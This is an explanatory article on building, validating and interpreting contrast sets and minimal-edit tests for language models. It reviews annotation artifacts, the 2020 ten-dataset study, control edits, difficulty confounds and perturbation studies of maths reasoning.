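# Contrast sets for reasoning, knowledge and contextual comprehension: how to build them, check them and compare them with broad benchmarks

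## What contrast sets are and what problem they address

A contrast set is a small group of test items for a language model that differ by minimal edits, most of which change the correct answer. One item, the pivot, usually comes from an existing test, and someone who knows the task well writes the others by changing a word or phrase in the pivot. For example, an item might give the sentence "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut" and ask which came first, the picking or the progression. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of events, so a model that gives the same answer to both versions has missed the effect of that word.

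Most scores that developers publish for language models come from broad benchmarks, which are large tests that cover many topics or skills and usually yield one average. The average is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label, the answer that the test's authors count as correct. It doesn't show how the model arrived at its answers. Contrast sets address that gap. The method took its present form in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020), which built contrast sets for ten existing datasets.

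### How a test can reward a shortcut

The traditional way to build a language test is to collect one large pool of items and split it at random into a training set and a test set. Because the split is random, any accidental regularity in the pool appears in both sets, so a model that learns the regularity in training scores higher on the test.

The best-known case is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes the hypothesis false, and "neutral" if it does neither. To get hundreds of thousands of items, the team showed photo captions to crowd workers and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

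The workers found quick ways to write contradictions. Saying that the people in a caption are asleep contradicts whatever they are doing. Many of the photos showed dogs, so mentioning a cat was an easy way to contradict the caption. As a result, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" are common in contradictions but almost never appear in entailment items, in either the training or the test set. In a count from *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023), all three are among the fifty content words most strongly tied to the contradiction label, although they have nothing to do with what entailment is.

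An annotation artifact is an accidental pattern of this kind, which lets a model guess the label without the intended ability. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested how well a model could do with such patterns by training a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, the classifier should do little better than always choosing the most common label, which gets 34.3% of the SNLI test items right, but it got 67.0%. They also traced some of the workers' habits to the single worked example in the instructions. Its premise described two dogs running through a field, and its hypotheses mentioned "animals outdoors" for entailment and pets on a couch for contradiction.

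The problem is in the sample as a whole, not in any single item. Pets on a couch do contradict dogs running through a field. This is why deleting the guessable items is a poor repair. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailment items, where it becomes a new clue. Collecting more items in the same way does not help either, since the new workers will have the same habits.

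Later benchmarks have the same weakness. TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, now pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) described each answer by six surface features, such as its length and the number of negations and hedges in it. A simple statistical classifier using only these features, without the question, told correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the signal came from negation, which is partly natural in a test about misconceptions, where the right answer is often "no". Even so, a system that knows nothing about the subject can get a fair share of the score.

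A strong model may be able to solve an inference item either by drawing the inference or by exploiting clues, and its benchmark score does not show which it did. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models on inference items with every noun deleted. The test included new items that could not have been in any model's training data, some written in the style of MultiNLI (a successor to SNLI) and some written to avoid its known clues. Without nouns, all eight models held up better on the MultiNLI-style items than on the clue-free ones, which suggests that they do exploit the clues. But they scored 93 to 98% on the clue-free items with nouns intact, so they can also draw the inference without those clues. The new items are few, and most were checked by a single volunteer, but the pattern was the same for every model.

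A model can also answer correctly without using the text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from biomedical yes/no questions, and the models they tested kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they had learned the facts in training. Knowledge that a model stores in training, rather than reads in the prompt, is called parametric knowledge. Relying on it is a problem when a test is meant to measure reading, but not when it is meant to measure medical knowledge.

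### The picture in two dimensions

Gardner and colleagues explain the remedy with a drawing in which every possible test item is a point on a flat surface and has one of two labels. The true border between the labels is winding and complicated. If the test points were sampled evenly from the whole surface, only a model that had learned this border would score well.

Now suppose that whole regions of the sample are empty because the people who wrote the items never wrote certain kinds, such as an SNLI entailment with a sleeping cat in it. A much simpler border, perhaps close to a straight line, then separates the remaining points, and a model trained on them will tend to find it. The test points come from the same sample and have the same gaps, so the simple border does well on them too, and the high score is misleading. A larger test would not expose the error, since the extra points would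 fall in the regions that are already full.

Filling all the gaps would be ideal. That is easy in two dimensions, but language varies in too many ways for anyone to cover them all, or even to list what is missing. Gardner and colleagues instead fill in one small neighbourhood at a time. They pick a test point as the pivot and place a tight cluster of new points around it, on both sides of the true border. The simple border was right about the pivot, but it cuts through the cluster in the wrong place or misses it altogether, so the model gets some of the new points wrong. Repeating this around many pivots produces a whole test.

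The edits have to be small so that the artifacts of the original stay in place while the correct answer changes. One SNLI premise reads "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", and its hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", is a contradiction. A model that has only learned to associate "no" with contradiction gets this right. Changing "with glasses" to "without glasses" in the premise makes the label entailment. The hypothesis still contains "no", so the model still answers "contradiction", which is now wrong. If the editor had instead changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses", the label would also have become entailment, but without the word "no" the same model might well have answered correctly.

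### Definitions

Gardner and colleagues state the idea formally. They treat a decision boundary as a division of all possible inputs into labels, which one can write as the set of all pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label. The local decision boundary around a pivot x is the part of that set close to x:

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here x′ is another input, y′ is its correct label, d is some measure of distance between inputs, and ε is a small number that sets how close x′ must be to x. A contrast set C(x) is any sample of points from this local boundary, typically chosen so that y′ differs from y, the pivot's label.

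A model passes a contrast set only if it gets every item right, that is, if ŷ(x′) = y′ for all (x′, y′) in C(x), where ŷ(x′) is the model's answer to x′. Contrast consistency is the share of sets that a model passes. Gardner and colleagues include the pivot when scoring, and it is simplest to treat it as a member of its own set. Some papers call this measure group consistency, or pair accuracy when each set has two items. The model that relies on "no" gets one of the two glasses items right, so its ordinary accuracy on the pair is 50% and its consistency is zero.

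The formula does not specify what d is for sentences or how to choose points within the distance ε. Gardner and colleagues settle both by expert judgment. People who know the task, preferably those who created the original dataset, write an x′ that they consider similar to x but different in a way that matters. A "minimal" change can therefore vary in size. The astronaut example changes one word, whereas one of their film reviews needed new wording in several places to turn from negative to positive, and both count as contrast sets by their standard. Consistency figures from different datasets are also not directly comparable, because different experts made the sets to different designs.

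Failing a contrast set is more conclusive than passing one. A failure shows that the model is wrong somewhere near the pivot, but nobody can label every input in the neighbourhood, so a model that passes may still be wrong on inputs that were not tested.

An answer-changing edit is a small edit that changes the correct answer, such as replacing "once" with "before". An answer-preserving edit, such as a paraphrase or a new surname for Colonel Collins, leaves the correct answer the same. An edit type is a tag for what the edit alters, such as event order, negation or a quantity, and it lets a tester see which kinds of change a model misses. Writers of edits make mistakes, so a validator (a person or a model) checks whether each item's gold label is right. The label flip rate is the share of edited items whose correct answer actually changed.

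### What contrast sets are not

Contrast sets are nearly the opposite of adversarial examples, though people often confuse the two. Making an adversarial example means searching for a change to the input that alters the model's answer but not the gold label, so the search depends on a particular model and its weaknesses. Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting a model while writing edits for a contrast set, because the edits would reflect that model's quirks and make a poor test of later models.

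Robustness tests also rely on answer-preserving edits, though not necessarily on edits aimed at one model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), the paper that introduced the CheckList method of testing language software, calls them invariance tests. For example, changing a place name or adding a typo should not change the prediction. CheckList also has "directional expectation" tests, in which the prediction should move in a stated direction, and these are closer to contrast sets. Invariance tests catch models that react to details they should ignore, but a model that gave the same answer to every question would pass them all. Answer-changing edits are needed to catch models that ignore relevant details. However, a model that changed its answer at the slightest edit could do well on answer-changing edits if the questions had only two possible answers, which is a good reason to include an occasional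 answer-preserving edit in a contrast set.

The term "contrast set" is sometimes used even when the edits are not meant to change the correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Using Contrast Sets* (Sanwal, 2024) replaced verbs, adjectives and adverbs in SNLI hypotheses with synonyms and called the result a contrast set. ELECTRA-small's accuracy fell from 89.9% on the original items to 72.5% on the altered ones. Because the synonyms were meant to preserve the meaning, this result concerns robustness to rewording and cannot support the paper's conclusion that models are too stable when the meaning changes. Some of the synonyms were also doubtful ("babbles" for "talks"), so flawed items may account for part of the drop. Readers who see the term in a paper should check whether the gold labels change.

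Researchers also make answer-changing edits to train models. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to revise film reviews and SNLI pairs so that a different label applied, without making unnecessary changes. The items look just like those in a contrast set, and the team used some of them for testing, but the main aim was to make models rely less on artifacts by training them on originals and revisions together. Gardner and colleagues keep their sets out of training. Edited data has regularities of its own, and a model trained on it could learn those instead.

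### Where the idea came from

Linguists have long used minimal pairs to work out which sounds a language treats as distinct. "Pat" and "bat" differ in one sound and mean different things, so p and b are distinct in English. In language model research, the term covers any two items that differ in one small respect and either have different correct answers or include only one that is acceptable.

The computer scientist Terry Winograd supplied the most famous pair in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence". Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a collection of such sentences as an alternative to the Turing test. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, a fuller version of the proposal by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, explains that the two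 words occur in much the same contexts, so word statistics should not help a program switch from one answer to the other. It also warns that some pairs fail to prevent this shortcut. If a sentence says that women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, or because "they" were carcinogenic, a program needs to know only that "pregnant" describes women and "carcinogenic" describes pills, and can ignore the rest of the sentence. In the challenge, a contestant would see just one sentence of each pair, chosen at random.

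In *BLiMP*, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) used minimal pairs on a much larger scale, generating 67 sets of 1,000 pairs automatically from templates. One sentence of each pair is grammatical and the other is not, as in "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". The model passes if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so it doesn't have to answer a question. GPT-2, the best model they tested, was correct on 81.5% of pairs, compared with 88.6% for individual human raters.

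Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that their method builds on this earlier work, and they specify what they added. They edit items from an existing test instead of writing new ones, so the edited items stay close to the material the test was meant to cover. They extend the pair to a set of any size. They give credit only when a model gets the whole set right, which they regard as closer to what researchers mean by "language understanding".

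## Turning an ability into a list of edits

An ability such as "reasoning" is too broad to help an editor decide which word to change. Gardner and colleagues recommend breaking it down first. The designer lists the phenomena that make up the ability, draws pivots from the test set, and edits each pivot to target something on the list. The list determines which failures the finished set can detect. A designer who starts instead with whatever words are easy to change will have to guess afterwards what the edits tested.

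### From the ability to the pivots

A definition of the ability should also say what doesn't count. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of them defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested terms. For such terms, the review suggests stating what is excluded, for example that reciting a memorised answer is not reasoning. It also advises measuring the parts of a composite ability separately.

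Items rarely draw on only one ability, however carefully that ability is defined. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated 16,108 items from existing benchmarks on 18 scales, each for one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning or understanding other minds. They found that many benchmarks require abilities their designers did not claim to test. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) found that LogiQA, known as a test of logical reasoning, depends most on reasoning about time and everyday causes, and only modestly on deduction. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) classifies 24 benchmarks as knowledge-centred or reasoning-centred by their dominant demand, because many require both. The designer should therefore note what else each item requires. If a reasoning test needs world knowledge, Bean and colleagues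 suggest first testing the model directly on that knowledge.

*Beyond Accuracy* offers a starting list of phenomena that suits most language tasks. It includes synonyms and antonyms, names, the order of events, negation, coreference (which person or thing a pronoun refers to), and who did what to whom. The designer makes a grid with a row for each phenomenon and a column for each type of test, then tries to fill the cells. In a user study, practitioners who worked this way wrote about twice as many tests as those who did not, and found almost three times as many bugs.

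A test of knowledge can start from concepts instead. In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) chose concepts such as "left" and "boss" from 11 domains and tied every item to the concept it tests, because failures on complex items are hard to explain. For instance, some tests of whether a model can infer another person's beliefs involve a transparent box. A model that fails may be bad at inferring beliefs, or it may not know what "transparent" implies.

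Pivots should represent the whole test, so random or stratified sampling is better than picking items that look easy to edit. The source of the pivots also matters. Bean and colleagues give the example of no-calculator exams, in which examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Success on these problems would not predict success with larger numbers, and small edits would not fix this because they would leave most of the numbers unchanged.

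Some pivots have no suitable edit. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, changed single logical operators in three sets of logic problems. In one set, they could change the answer to only 22 problems this way, too few to analyse. A designer should record how many pivots were unusable and why, since the results apply only to the kind of item that can be suitably edited.

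### Three sets from one passage

The invented passage "A cook shelves an iron pan at noon and a copper pan at one" illustrates how to choose the edits. It can serve as a pivot for tests of context, knowledge and reasoning, with a different question for each.

| Ability | Question | Answer | Answer-changing edit | New answer | Control edit (same answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Which went up first? | The iron pan | Swap the times | The copper pan | The times become ten and eleven |
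| Knowledge | Will a magnet hold the noon pan or the one o'clock pan? | The noon pan | Swap the metals | The one o'clock pan | The metals become cast iron and aluminium |
| Reasoning | A third goes up as long after the second as the second after the first; when? | Two o'clock | "as long" becomes "twice as long" | Three o'clock | "as long" becomes "just as long" |

Ideally, an edit changes the answer only through the phenomenon it targets. The context edit comes close, since a reader who knows nothing about metals can still see that the copper pan now goes up first. The knowledge edit isolates its target less well, because swapping the metals produces the same events as swapping the times. Either way, the copper pan goes up at noon and the iron pan at one. The two sets therefore differ mainly in their questions, and the knowledge question requires everything the context question does, plus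 a fact about magnets.

This overlap limits what we can conclude from each set. If a model answers "the iron pan" to both versions of the context question, it has ignored the times, perhaps by choosing whichever pan the passage mentions first, and no gap in its knowledge of metals could cause that. But it could fail differently if it doesn't know how clocks work. A model that reads noon as 12 and one as 1, and takes the smaller number to be earlier, will get both versions wrong. It will still get the control right, because ten does come before eleven, so we can identify the mistake from this pattern of answers.

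A model can fail the knowledge set for at least three reasons. It may lack the fact that magnets hold iron but not copper, it may have misidentified the pan that went up at noon, or it may have got both right and failed to combine them. The context set tests the reading, and a question without the passage ("Will a magnet hold a copper pan?") tests the fact. If the model passes both tests and still fails the knowledge set, it most likely failed to combine the fact with the passage, so reporting a gap in knowledge would be wrong.

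In the reasoning set, a model can answer the pivot correctly without calculating, because "two" is the next time in the series after noon and one. The edit makes that answer wrong. A model that still answers "two" has ignored "twice" or continued the series, whereas one that answers "four" has probably taken the change into account but miscalculated. An error could come from bad arithmetic or from misreading the two original times, and the reasoning set can't show which, so it too needs to be used with the context set. The reasoning set does not test the model's knowledge of metals.

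### Control edits

Every answer-changing edit should have an answer-preserving companion that is as similar to it as possible. For example, "twice as long" and "just as long" both add one word before "as long", but only "twice" changes the answer. A model that handles any unfamiliar wording there badly will tend to fail on both, while one that fails only on "twice" has trouble working out how the word affects the answer.

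Thatikonda and colleagues made this comparison with FOLIO, a set of problems about whether a conclusion follows from some premises. They changed one logical operator at a time, for example "or" to "and", and used a theorem prover to determine whether the answer changed. They tested seven small open models from 2024 and 2025. The models' accuracy moved by less than 6 points in either direction when the answer stayed the same, but fell by 5 to 29 points when it changed. The answer-changing condition had only 50 edits, so the figures for single models are rough, but all seven models did worse in it. Sensitivity to wording alone would not produce the difference between the two conditions.

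The average score on the controls can stay steady even when many individual results change. In a related experiment, Gemma 3 27B scored 81% on FOLIO before an answer-preserving edit and 82% after it, but its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right on 16% of the edited problems. A tester should count such changes as well as compare averages, and should run the unedited items twice to measure how much the answers vary without an edit.

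A model can score high on the controls without having understood the edits. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) applied answer-preserving and answer-changing edits to the same 345 puzzles, in which a chain of premises leads to one of two answers. Early in training, the model got 79.4% of the answer-preserving versions and 62.6% of the answer-changing versions right. By the last checkpoint, it got 96.8% and 20.9% right. The model was probably ignoring the edits by then, since random guessing would have scored about 50% on the answer-changing versions.

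### Tagging the edits and keeping models out

The designer should label each edit with its type before running any model. Gardner and colleagues recommend this because sorting errors into categories afterwards has its own pitfalls. Someone who has already seen the failures can easily choose categories to fit them. Labels can also cover more than one aspect of an item. Ivanova and colleagues record whether a contrast relies on an antonym, a negation or a swap of two names, and whether the item tests its concept directly or indirectly.

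Gardner and colleagues' rule against consulting a model while writing edits has one exception. A designer may try a model on a few early edits to decide which phenomena to focus on, as long as this is separate from the actual writing.

Good evidence supports their caution. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four datasets by removing the items that were easy for a chosen model, and repeated this with 18 models from that period. On one inference dataset, most models scored 80 to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking of the models also came to depend on which model was used for filtering, and scores fell most for models built on that one. Filtering also kept a disproportionate share of the items on which human annotators disagreed.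 Two existing datasets, whose writers had tried to produce items that a particular model would get wrong, showed signs of similar problems.

When a model writes the items itself, the bias instead favours that model. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts for a translation test, translate all the texts, and score the translations. Each model ranked itself first. The models' average advantage on their own texts was 0.26 to 0.55 of a rank when they also scored the translations, and 0.09 to 0.24 when an independent metric scored them. The smaller figures apply to a contrast set with fixed gold labels, which does not need a model as judge. They come from translation out of languages with little training data, where each model's writing is most repetitive, and the effect in English is probably weaker.

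### The ten-dataset study of 2020

Gardner and colleagues wrote up to about a thousand edited items for each of their ten datasets, usually taking one to three minutes per item.

The DROP contrast set shows how to turn a list of phenomena into a list of edits. DROP is meant to test reasoning with numbers, and asks questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, mostly on American football games, census results and wars. The crowd workers who wrote the questions left several shortcuts in them. The most common answer to "How many...?" was 2, questions about the order of events usually followed the order of the paragraph, and many questions needed only one step of reasoning.

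The team used three strategies. They added reasoning steps to questions about wars and the census, following patterns already common in the football questions, such as asking for the difference between two quantities. They inverted part of a question's meaning, for example by changing "shortest" to "longest". They also changed the order of events, either by rearranging them in the question or passage or by changing their dates.

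The contrast set for parsing (working out a sentence's grammatical structure) covers a single phenomenon, which is whether a prepositional phrase attaches to a noun or a verb. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" attaches to the noun "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it attaches to the verb "demanded". One annotator wrote 150 such edits, half changing the attachment from verb to noun and half from noun to verb.

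The team then tested one system per dataset, each at or near the best available at the time. All the systems date from 2019 or earlier, and each was trained on the original dataset's training items.

| Dataset | Task | System | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Reasoning with numbers in a paragraph | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | RoBERTa | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
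| UD English | Parsing | Biaffine + ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| NLVR2 | Judging a sentence about two photos | LXMERT | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| ROPES | Applying a stated cause to a new situation | RoBERTa | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| Quoref | Coreference in a passage | XLNet-QA | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES | Order of two events | CogCompTime 2.0 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
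| IMDb | Positive or negative film review | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Argument for or against a claim | RoBERTa | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |

The scores for DROP and Quoref are F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the gold label. ROPES and MC-TACO require an exact match, and the remaining scores are percentages correct.

Every system did worse on the edited items, but by very different amounts. The largest fall was 25.7 points, on DROP. On IMDb and PERSPECTRUM, the systems still got more than three quarters of the sets entirely right, and Gardner and colleagues conclude that models were already fairly good at what those datasets test.

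The parsing result is the most informative about how a system fails. If success on the two versions were independent, the parser would have passed about 30% of the pairs (0.647 × 0.460). It passed 17.3%, so success on one version tended to go with failure on the other. A parser would produce this result if it always attached the "with" phrase in "demanded talks with" to the same word, regardless of what followed "with". Gardner and colleagues reach the same diagnosis. They also contrast the 17.3% with a score of 95.7% for this type of parser on a standard parsing test, but part of that gap comes from the choice of sentences. Before any editing, the parser got only 64.7% of these attachments right, compared with 79% for prepositions in general.

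The system may have scored lower on the edited items because they were harder or less clear than the originals. To check this, team members who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original items and one edit of each for four datasets, which did not include DROP. Their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb, 1.2 on PERSPECTRUM, 3.0 on ROPES and 6.8 on Quoref (from 95.2 to 88.4). The small falls on IMDb and PERSPECTRUM mostly rule out this explanation for those two datasets. On Quoref, the human fall is nearly half the system's 15.1 points, so a good part of the system's loss may come from harder or noisier items.

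The team also broke some results down by edit type. In a set of 100 edited DROP items, MTMSN scored 67.5 F1 on items with added reasoning steps, 53.2 on inverted meanings and 47.3 on reordered events. The reordering group had only 25 items, so the 20-point gap between it and the added steps amounts to about five answers, which is weak evidence that event order is the model's weakest point. On MATRES, the system was right on 66.5% of edits that changed the order in which the text mentions the events and 60.0% of edits to words such as "before". These groups had roughly 200 and 100 items, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

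### When an edit makes the item harder

An edit can make an item harder as well as different. A lower score on the edited items could then mean that the model missed the change, or that it noticed the change but could not do the extra work. This is the difficulty confound, and it is clearest when an edit adds reasoning steps. For example, the pivot might require the model to find only one number, while the edited question asks for the difference between two, so the model must find both and subtract.

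Changing only the difficulty of questions can shift scores as much as most of the drops in the 2020 study. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) edited questions solely to make them harder or easier. The harder versions cut the average accuracy of a group of language models from 45.0% to 29.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 60.6% to 36.8% on a set of mixed reasoning tasks. The easier versions raised accuracy by 32 and 29 points respectively. Making the GSM8K problems easier raised the accuracy of one older model, Llama 3 8B, from 43.1% to 94.1%.

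Extra steps can lower a score even when each step is easy. Zhou and colleagues call this amalgamation. In their example, an exercise contains ten simple additions and counts as correct only if every sum is right. If its errors are independent, a model that gets 95% of single sums right would pass about 60% of such exercises (0.95 to the tenth power). The exercise requires no more skill at addition than a single sum, but the lower score makes the model look much worse at addition.

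Gardner and colleagues were aware of the risk. They write that a contrast set should test the dataset's original intent more thoroughly, not "introduce new challenges", and they took their extra DROP steps from patterns in the training data. But some Quoref edits added a step by changing a question about a person into one about that person's father, and some ROPES edits made the situation more complicated. On DROP, the items with added steps scored highest of the three groups, which suggests that extra steps were not the main reason for the fall in scores. This evidence is weak because the team did not publish separate scores for each group's pivots, and the pivots for the added-step items may have been easier to begin with.

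Control edits usually leave difficulty unchanged, so they can't show how much of a fall in performance comes from the changed answer and how much from added difficulty. Thatikonda and colleagues acknowledge that reaching a new answer often takes substantially different reasoning, which may explain part of the sharp fall they found on answer-changing edits. Some designers separate the two effects from the start. In MATH-Perturb, according to *Beyond Normalization* (2026), one group of edits preserves a problem's solution structure and difficulty, while another changes the solution and makes the problem harder.

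The simplest remedy is to replace a step instead of adding one. In the cook example, "twice as long" is harder than "as long" because it adds a doubling. If the pivot already says "twice as long" (three o'clock) and the edit changes this to "three times as long" (four o'clock), both versions need a multiplication. Where an edit has to add a step, the designer can write half of the edits in reverse, starting from the longer question and removing the step. The parsing set was balanced this way, with 75 edits in each direction. People should also answer both versions of a sample of questions from every edit type, especially the types that add work.

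The wrong answers help to separate the two explanations. A model that ignores an edit gives the pivot's old answer, while a model that can't solve the new item may give any of the wrong answers. On FOLIO, Thatikonda and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gave the old answer after 42% of the answer-changing edits. Qwen3-4B did so after only 16%, although its accuracy fell by almost 23 points, and they attributed this drop to difficulty. The count can mislead because FOLIO has only three possible answers (true, false and uncertain), so a model that can't solve the item will often give the old one by chance. Questions with open answers, such as a time of day, make the two explanations much easier to distinguish.

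## Testing reasoning: edits that make the familiar solution fail

A test of reasoning should distinguish a model that works out an answer from one that remembers the answer or a method that usually gives it. For example, suppose six colleagues each shake hands once with every other colleague. There are 15 handshakes, because each person shakes five hands and the total of 30 counts every handshake twice. Changing the colleagues to cousins leaves the answer and the method the same. Changing six to eight makes the answer 28, so a memorized "15" is wrong, but multiplying and halving still works. Now suppose the six colleagues each send a birthday card to every other colleague. There are 30 cards, because Ann's card to Ben and Ben's card to Ann are counted separately, and a model that still halves the total will answer 15.

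*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit simple if the original method still solves the problem and hard if it does not. Changing a name or a number is usually a simple edit. It can catch a model that has memorised the answer, but a model that has memorised the method will pass. A hard edit also tests whether the model notices that the method no longer fits.

### Changing names and numbers

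Programs can make simple edits in bulk. Someone turns a problem into a template, with blanks for the names and numbers and a formula for the answer, and a program fills in the blanks. In 2024 Srivastava and colleagues used this method to build Functional-MATH from MATH, a collection of American competition problems. The models they tested, of which GPT-4 was the best, lost 58 to 80% of their accuracy on the new versions. A model that solved half of the originals would therefore solve only 10 to 21% of the variants. Huang and colleagues made simple edits to other MATH problems and found much smaller drops in nearly all of their 18 models, most of them from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, fell from 57.0% to 55.2%.

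In GSM-Symbolic, the best-known study of this kind, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, generated 50 variants of each, and tested 25 models. The models did worse on the variants than on the originals, and the team suggested that this showed limits in the models' logical reasoning.

That conclusion has not held up well. A model that struggles with a problem tends to get many of its variants wrong, so 50 variants of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) allowed for this when they retested 20 of the models, all open and with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Only eight showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. When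 the retest adjusted for the size of the numbers, the change remained significant in only four of the eight.

Długosz and colleagues also looked for the causes of the remaining drops in performance. The small model phi-2 no longer did significantly worse on the variants when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic, so its weakness was probably in calculation. For two other models, the best explanation they found was reliance on patterns learned in training.

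The retest doesn't prove that the other 12 models were unaffected. With 100 originals, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points, so the retest could easily miss a fall of a few points.

### Counting flips

Some studies count changes in individual answers because averages can hide them. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made 677 pairs from GSM8K problems. In 341 pairs they replaced the characters' names, and in 336 they changed only the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but failed the edited version, which has the same correct answer.

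| Model | All pairs | Names changed | Number format changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These rates count only changes from right to wrong, so they can be high even if accuracy doesn't fall. If a model solved 70% of the originals and 70% of the edited versions, and success on one were independent of success on the other, it would go from right to wrong on 21% of the pairs (0.7 × 0.3) and from wrong to right on another 21%. Han and colleagues report neither the number of changes from wrong to right nor the accuracy on the originals.

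The highest rate, 63.1% for Mistral 7B in the number-format group, is also difficult to reconcile with other results. The rates are shares of all pairs, and a model can flip only on problems it first solved, so Mistral 7B must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals in that group. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested a later version of the same model on 1,000 GSM8K problems and measured an accuracy of 39.7%. Different prompts or a different selection of problems might explain the gap, but without an explanation, the 63.1% is weak evidence that a change of format causes so many failures.

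A flip measure can also exaggerate by taking the worst of several results. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) starts with problems that a model always solves and rewrites them in seven ways, such as rephrasing, adding distracting details or introducing typing errors. It counts a success as "robust" if accuracy falls by at most 10 points on every kind of rewrite, and as "spurious" if it falls by 25 points or more on any of them. Testing seven kinds of rewrite makes it more likely that a model will be labelled "spurious" by chance. If a model made four attempts at each kind, with a 95% chance of success on every attempt, it would fail at least once in 28 attempts about 76% of the time. A single failure in four attempts is a 25-point drop, which is enough for the "spurious" label.

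The same problem arises when a test requires consistency across many versions. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked seven open models more than 60 million questions about whether a short list contains a given item. Average accuracy was 98.6%, but reordering a list sometimes changed a model's answer. Llama 3.3 70B correctly denied that "Hearts, Clubs, Spades" contains "East" but answered incorrectly when the last two suits were swapped. A list of four items has 24 possible orders, so a model that makes random errors on 0.5% of questions would get at least one order wrong for about 11% of lists.

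A more direct test of memory is to change one number in a problem and check whether the model still gives the old answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with school maths problems that a model could solve without writing out any reasoning, and allowed ten attempts at each edited problem. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave the old answer at least once on 32% of the English problems when it had to answer immediately, and on 20% when it could reason first.

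Those figures are upper limits. The old answer was still right for about 10% of the edited problems. If the model solved them, they account for roughly half of the 20%. An occasional slip is also more likely to appear in ten attempts than in one. Even so, the drop from 32% to 20% suggests that reasoning helped the model use the new number.

### Typing errors, rewording and impossible premises

Newer models still lose accuracy on some answer-preserving edits, but the edits also need careful checking. In an August 2026 study, Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 100 GSM8K problems, with and without typing errors in a tenth of the words in each problem. With reasoning off, the model solved 97 of the clean problems, 93 with wrong-key errors and 82 with swapped characters. With reasoning on, it solved 96, 87 and 73.

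Zhu and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes the damage worse. But swapping characters can turn "48" into "84", which changes the problem and its answer. In an analysis of four open models, a previously correct answer became wrong 77% of the time when the error was in a number, and 33% of the time otherwise. GPT-5.4 may therefore have lost points for correctly solving altered problems, so edits meant to preserve the answer should leave digits unchanged. The nine-point gap between 82 and 73 could also be due to chance in a sample of 100.

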